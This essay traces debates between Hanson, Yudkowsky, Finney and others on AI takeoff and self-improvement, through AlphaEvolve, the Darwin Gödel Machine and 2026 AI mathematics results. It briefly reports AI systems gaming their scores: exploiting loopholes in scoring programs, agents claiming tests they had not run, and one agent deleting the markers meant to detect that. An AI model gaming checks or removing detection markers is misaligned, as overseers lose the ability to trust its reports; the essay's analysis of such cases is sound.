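Michael Vassar's reply to Goetz bears on both questions. Vassar noted that exponentially growing investment in chip making seemed to produce even faster exponential growth in the number of features on a chip. Returns were increasing by that measure, but diminishing if measured by how many moves ahead a chess program could look. Whether Goetz was right about chips therefore depended on the metric.

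Vassar added that human chess players seem to gain rank roughly in line with their training, while programs need exponential increases in speed. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that people learn the regularities of chess instead of searching the raw tree of moves. He agreed that returns to raw search are logarithmic. This is a better answer than he gave in 1998 to Finney's suggestion that intelligence might just be search, but it holds only if there are regularities to find and they don't get steadily harder to find.

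Goetz called "flatline or blow up" the most important and controversial claim in the post, and said it was convincing only if nothing in the process counteracted growth. Yudkowsky asked for a plausible example other than diminishing returns, which he thought the historical record nearly ruled out. He suggested that bureaucracies slow human economies only because people are stupid and have conflicting incentives, and that an AI would suppress any such mechanism in itself.

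Part of his historical evidence was how quickly evolution had got from chimp to human. Goetz replied that this shows little unless evolution reliably produces smarter creatures. Conditions may have favoured intelligence for a while, and humans are discussing it because they are the result. Goetz also answered the point about bureaucracy, saying that societies and AIs both grow more complex until they can barely manage themselves, so a smarter system is still stupid relative to its own problems.

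He wanted to see equations with specific numbers before he would accept that a foom was almost inevitable. Yudkowsky did not believe that mathematics could predict the course of a hard takeoff, because real progress would come in jumps and hit bottlenecks, and recursion would amplify both. Goetz objected that someone who can't make quantitative predictions can't say that a foom might take an hour or a day but not six months. That seems right, and Yudkowsky needed to give more support for his confidence that AI would not improve on a human timescale.

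Goetz was questioning the first year or decade, when people would still do the work of improving the AI and it would still rely on the human economy for parts. Yudkowsky had described the same stage to Finney. If that stage lasted for years, people would have some warning. Goetz did not deny that things would eventually move too fast for humans.

### Which side Finney took

Finney also commented on *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson's post of 22 November 2008 about a takeoff driven by brain emulations. The commenter Tim Tyler had called the idea of emulated brains a joke hardly worth criticising, and Finney suspected that many people shared this scepticism. Hanson's scenario seemed to him an outlier among futurists and computer scientists, just as Yudkowsky's fast takeoff was arguably an outlier among AI researchers. Yudkowsky had expressed doubts about whether his position was an outlier, and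 Finney wondered whether Hanson felt the same way about his own.

Hanson replied to Finney that most of the brain researchers he had happened to meet thought emulation was feasible within a century. He said almost nobody else had detailed opinions about how it would affect society, so there was hardly a body of opinion there for him to be an outlier from.

In the comments that a signature or a reply confirms as his, Finney doesn't say whether Hanson or Yudkowsky was more likely to be right. His questions about the memory algorithm challenge Yudkowsky's example, but they don't mean he agreed with Hanson. He had described both men's forecasts as unusual, though an unusual forecast can still be correct.

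## How Finney's questions fared from 2009 to 2026

The corresponding chapter of Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2013 book omits Finney's question about the memory algorithm. Michael Vassar's remark about chess, from the same thread, reached print only because Yudkowsky discussed it in his next post.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in June 2011, this time in person, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. They argued over whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers and industrialists had of theirs. According to *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, Yudkowsky led the audience vote 45 to 40 before the debate and trailed 32 to 33 afterwards. Hanson gave the shift little weight because contrarians usually gain votes in such debates.

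### Looking for a unit of intelligence

One listener complained that Hanson kept calling intelligence poorly defined, when Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already defined it. Their measure adds up the reward an agent can expect in every environment that a computer could simulate, and gives simpler environments more weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

Here V(π, μ) is the expected reward of agent π in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces μ. This would give Finney a single number for ranking machines. But no program can calculate K in general, so a machine choosing its successor would have to approximate it. The measure also weights environments by their simplicity, which may have little to do with how well an agent designs other agents. The Browns, the idiot-savant engineers in Finney's 1998 example, might score badly and still be the best choice.

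In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much an AI gains when it uses its thinking to become better at thinking. He called this the return on cognitive reinvestment and described three scenarios using k, the ratio of each gain to the one before.

In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Each step in performance takes exponentially more computing, so w units of work improve performance by only log w. This is close to Finney's 1998 suggestion that intelligence might just be search. If the AI reinvests its gain, the improvement becomes log(w + log w). With a million units of work and logarithms to base 10, the first round yields 6 and the second 6.0000026. Yudkowsky imagined a world where people could build copies of John von Neumann's mind, but millions of copies accomplished only logarithmically more than one.

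In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, and AI gradually speeds up a world economy in which no single system matters much. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, though he noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. Yudkowsky's own case for an "intelligence explosion", with k well above 1, rested partly on human evolution. He argued that better brains had not become exponentially harder to evolve, because going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it.

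Yudkowsky had told Phil Goetz in 2008 that mathematics could not predict the course of a hard takeoff. In 2013 he still did not expect precise predictions, but he now wanted each side to write down its curve of returns, so that people could use historical evidence to rule some of them out. This partly met Goetz's request.

Even knowing k would not be enough to determine the speed. Yudkowsky's example is Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor, in which k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The doubling was slow because the chain reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that arrive late. With the same k but no late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. A doubling takes about 1,156 rounds in both cases, but each round is much shorter without the late neutrons.

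The same applies to AI. If each version is 20 percent better than the last, ability doubles in just under four rounds. Doubling then takes about four hours if each round lasts an hour, and nearly a year if each lasts three months. Yudkowsky would reply that a better AI also shortens the rounds, but there is a limit to how much it can shorten them if they consist of long training runs or physical experiments.

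All these calculations assume a unit for measuring the gains. Yudkowsky quoted the philosopher David Chalmers, who thought the key issue was whether a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. The answer can depend on the scale. Suppose four successive machines score 1, 2, 4 and 8 on some test. On a logarithmic scale they score 0, 1, 2 and 3, so growth that looks exponential on one scale looks steady on the other. The time each machine takes to design the next doesn't depend on the scale, and it may be more useful than any score for understanding a takeoff.

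Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) came closer to Finney's wording. Programmers can compare two programs that do the same job by their speed or error rate. With general-purpose software, Yampolskiy wrote, a gain in one area may come with a loss in another, which makes it hard to claim that the new version is an improvement. He suggested estimating intelligence with IQ tests adapted for machines. Finney had suggested the same in 1998, but also recognized that the machines would outgrow the tests.

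Yampolskiy also asked what "self" means in self-improvement if the system replaces most of its code in each generation. He proposed calling the process "recursive source-code improvement" to avoid the question. The new name doesn't help with goal drift, the reason Finney had cared about the difference between one improving machine and a series of new ones. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working software that improved itself recursively.

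### Programs that improve code against a score

Ten years later, some systems came much closer. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, people supply a program and the metric Finney asked about, in the form of a way to score the program. Gemini language models propose changes, a computer runs and scores each new version, and the models draw on the best versions to propose more changes. The score can be anything a computer can calculate, such as running time or the number of multiplications.

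AlphaEvolve improved some algorithms that people had studied for decades. Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices (square tables of numbers) using 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a way to do it with 48 when the entries are complex numbers. It also made a routine used to train Gemini 23 percent faster, which shortened the whole training run by 1 percent.

That last gain does feed back into AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini, but only weakly. DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said that the feedback took months to reach the next version. Faster training makes the model smarter only if engineers use the time they save to train it further, and 1 percent more training makes very little difference. This closely resembles the optimizing compiler that Finney used as a comparison.

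Scores can also mislead. Mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, including Terence Tao, found that it exploited loopholes in their scoring programs, such as a tolerance for rounding errors, so they had to write the programs carefully enough to leave no loopholes.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues built in 2025, edits itself more directly. It is a coding agent, meaning a language model with instructions and tools for working on software. In each round, an agent from a growing archive rewrites its own instructions and tools to make a new agent. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks and joins the archive if it still works. Weaker agents stay in the archive too, because a poor design sometimes leads to a good one.

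The metric, the share of tasks solved, rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a test made from real bugs in open-source software, and from about 14 to 31 percent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version in which the original agent, never updated, wrote all the changes. That version improved less, so some of the gains came from agents getting better at modifying agents. The metric overlaps with the ability to self-improve, since editing an agent is itself a programming task.

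The system improved its tools and working methods, but the language model inside the agent, its equivalent of a brain, never changed. That makes it more like Engelbart's team than like the AI in Yudkowsky's example. Hanson might add that Engelbart's tools never produced as large a gain, at least not on any test.

The system's agents also cheated by sometimes reporting tests they had not run. The researchers added markers to detect this and asked the system to fix the problem. One agent, which had been told what the markers were for, got a perfect score by removing them. Yudkowsky's 2008 answer to Finney was that a sophisticated AI would know what each part of its code was for, but this assumes the AI cares about that purpose and not just the score.

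### New algorithms for old problems

Finney doubted that most standard algorithms could be improved much. In autumn 2026, AI improved several of the most studied ones. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts solving 372 major open problems in mathematics. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that, if the proofs held up, his field had progressed more in a day than in the previous three decades. He added that the AI had solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems it was given.

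One of the manuscripts was about multiplying matrices. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps for two n-by-n matrices, and researchers had spent decades lowering the exponent. Bill Gasarch, Fortnow's co-blogger at Computational Complexity, recalled in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that Google DeepMind had reached 2.37117 in August. OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October, which means about a fifth as many steps for matrices with a million rows, ignoring constant factors. In late November OpenAI proved that 2.25 is optimal for arithmetic circuits, the standard model of such calculations. Gasarch had thought 2.25 might be optimal, but it had never occurred to him that anyone would prove it.

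Finney had asked what happens if the AI works on an algorithm for a while and can't see how to improve it. In this case, a proof showed that no better exponent exists. Such a proof could help a self-improving AI, which would then know to look elsewhere. But the AI would also have used up one source of gains, as the compiler has after its first pass.

The result that bears most on Finney's 1998 argument about search concerns 3-SAT. This problem asks whether any way of setting n variables to true or false satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts. The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi put forward in 1999, held that for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes it. As Fortnow explained in Computational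 Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), its running time is, apart from a polynomial factor,

2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

The exponent here grows more slowly than n, so it eventually falls below cn however small c is, but this can require a very large n. If the hidden constant is 1 and logarithms are to base 2, the exponent is exactly n at 65,536 variables, so the algorithm is no faster than trying every possibility. The exponent doesn't fall to half of n until there are 2^256 variables, which is not far short of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

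The actual algorithm is worse than this simplified version. Szeider used the paper's own settings to calculate when the algorithm stops being an exhaustive search (*OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*). Even the faster of the paper's two versions tries every possibility on all inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large.

Subexponential algorithms can also be far slower than polynomial ones. At n = 2^64, an algorithm that takes n³ steps would need 2^192 steps, while the formula above gives 2 to the power of about 14 billion billion. P versus NP, which asks whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly, is still open. Fortnow noted that the new method gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, another hard search problem, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

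The refutation weakens Finney's argument in theory but hardly affects it in practice. If solving 3-SAT took 2^(cn) steps, every tenfold increase in computing power would add the same number of variables to the largest problem a machine could solve. The hypothesis that no algorithm could do better was wrong, but the algorithm that refutes it is faster only on inputs that nobody will ever have.

Practical solvers avoid the limit in another way, by using conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). When a CDCL solver reaches a contradiction, it works out which choices caused it and records a new condition that stops it from repeating them. These solvers often handle industrial problems with millions of variables, because those problems have structure that a worst-case bound doesn't account for. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicted that no version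 of the new algorithm would ever beat CDCL. CDCL's success favours Yudkowsky's 2008 point that a mind can search the regularities of a problem instead of all its possibilities.

Theory and practice differ just as much in linear programming, which finds the best plan under many constraints, such as the cheapest way to supply a chain of shops. The constraints define a many-sided shape, and the widely used simplex method moves along its edges from corner to corner until it reaches the best corner. In November 2026 OpenAI released solutions to "the two big open problems in optimization", as Huiberts called them in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*.

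The first was the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which said that the shortest walk between any two corners never needs more steps than some polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. The mathematician Gil Kalai reported that it is false in a 2026 post, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*. Even a simplex method that always chose the best edge could therefore need an enormous number of steps on some shapes. OpenAI's other result was a linear programming algorithm with a polynomial limit on its arithmetic steps that doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have.

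Companies that plan deliveries may not notice either result. Huiberts had told Quanta Magazine, in *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025), that the simplex method "has always run fast, and nobody's seen it not be fast". A proof that it could be slow on some shapes doesn't slow it down on others, and a new algorithm with a better guarantee still has to beat it on real problems.

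Finney first asked by what measure a new memory algorithm would be better, and whether these results count as improvements depends almost entirely on the measure. AI greatly improved the worst-case bounds, so if Finney's doubt was about theory, he was wrong. But the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis did not improve running time on inputs that people actually have. An AI that installed the new 3-SAT algorithm in itself would be no smarter, because it would just be doing exhaustive search.

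He had also wondered whether improving an algorithm would take a super-genius or be mechanical once someone understood it. The 3-SAT case suggests that the first step can be much harder than later ones. Specialists had failed for decades to find such an algorithm, yet Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days of OpenAI's. However, they were aiming for simplicity, not a faster algorithm.

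If anything here leads to a cycle of self-improvement, it will be applying the skill used to find these algorithms to AI research. OpenAI's proof and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) both came with versions that the program Lean can check, so the AI could check conclusively whether it had succeeded. No comparable program can check whether a new way of training an AI will produce a smarter one. Researchers have to train the AI and test it, which takes time and again raises the problem of what to test.

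### What Hanson and Yudkowsky said later

In October 2017 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that had learned Go only by playing against itself. Yudkowsky counted it as evidence for his side because it played better without human knowledge of the game. In 2021 he wrote that deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than the picture he had argued for in 2008. Much of that progress came from larger training runs, not from an AI rewriting its code, and he treated the two as separate. He thought more training might carry an AI to a threshold, probably not far above human ability and perhaps below it, from which it could improve itself to superintelligence. Self-improvement might be easier, he thought, for an AI whose parts were more modular and easier to test separately than a human's, which is close to the answer he gave Finney in 1998.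 AI's progress in mathematics by 2026 fits his expectation of speed. Fortnow wrote in 2022 that AI was a long way from checking the informal proofs in his papers, and less than five years later it was finding proofs itself.

After the 2011 debate, Hanson concluded that one team was quite unlikely to find an architectural innovation that would take it from tiny to ruling the world within weeks. AlphaGo Zero did not change his mind. He replied to Yudkowsky that computer science had long produced simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, but that no small set of them had come close to general intelligence. He expected more such tools and doubted that AlphaGo Zero was anywhere near the last one needed. Go also has an unusually clear metric, since the rules determine who won. In 2023, with ChatGPT in wide use, Hanson still thought that a foom required an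 unlikely combination of assumptions, including an AI that improved far faster than its rivals without its owners noticing in time. The 2026 results give some support to his view on locality. Anthropic posted its own refutation of the exponential time hypothesis a day after OpenAI's announcement, and in November both companies proved that VP and VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different.
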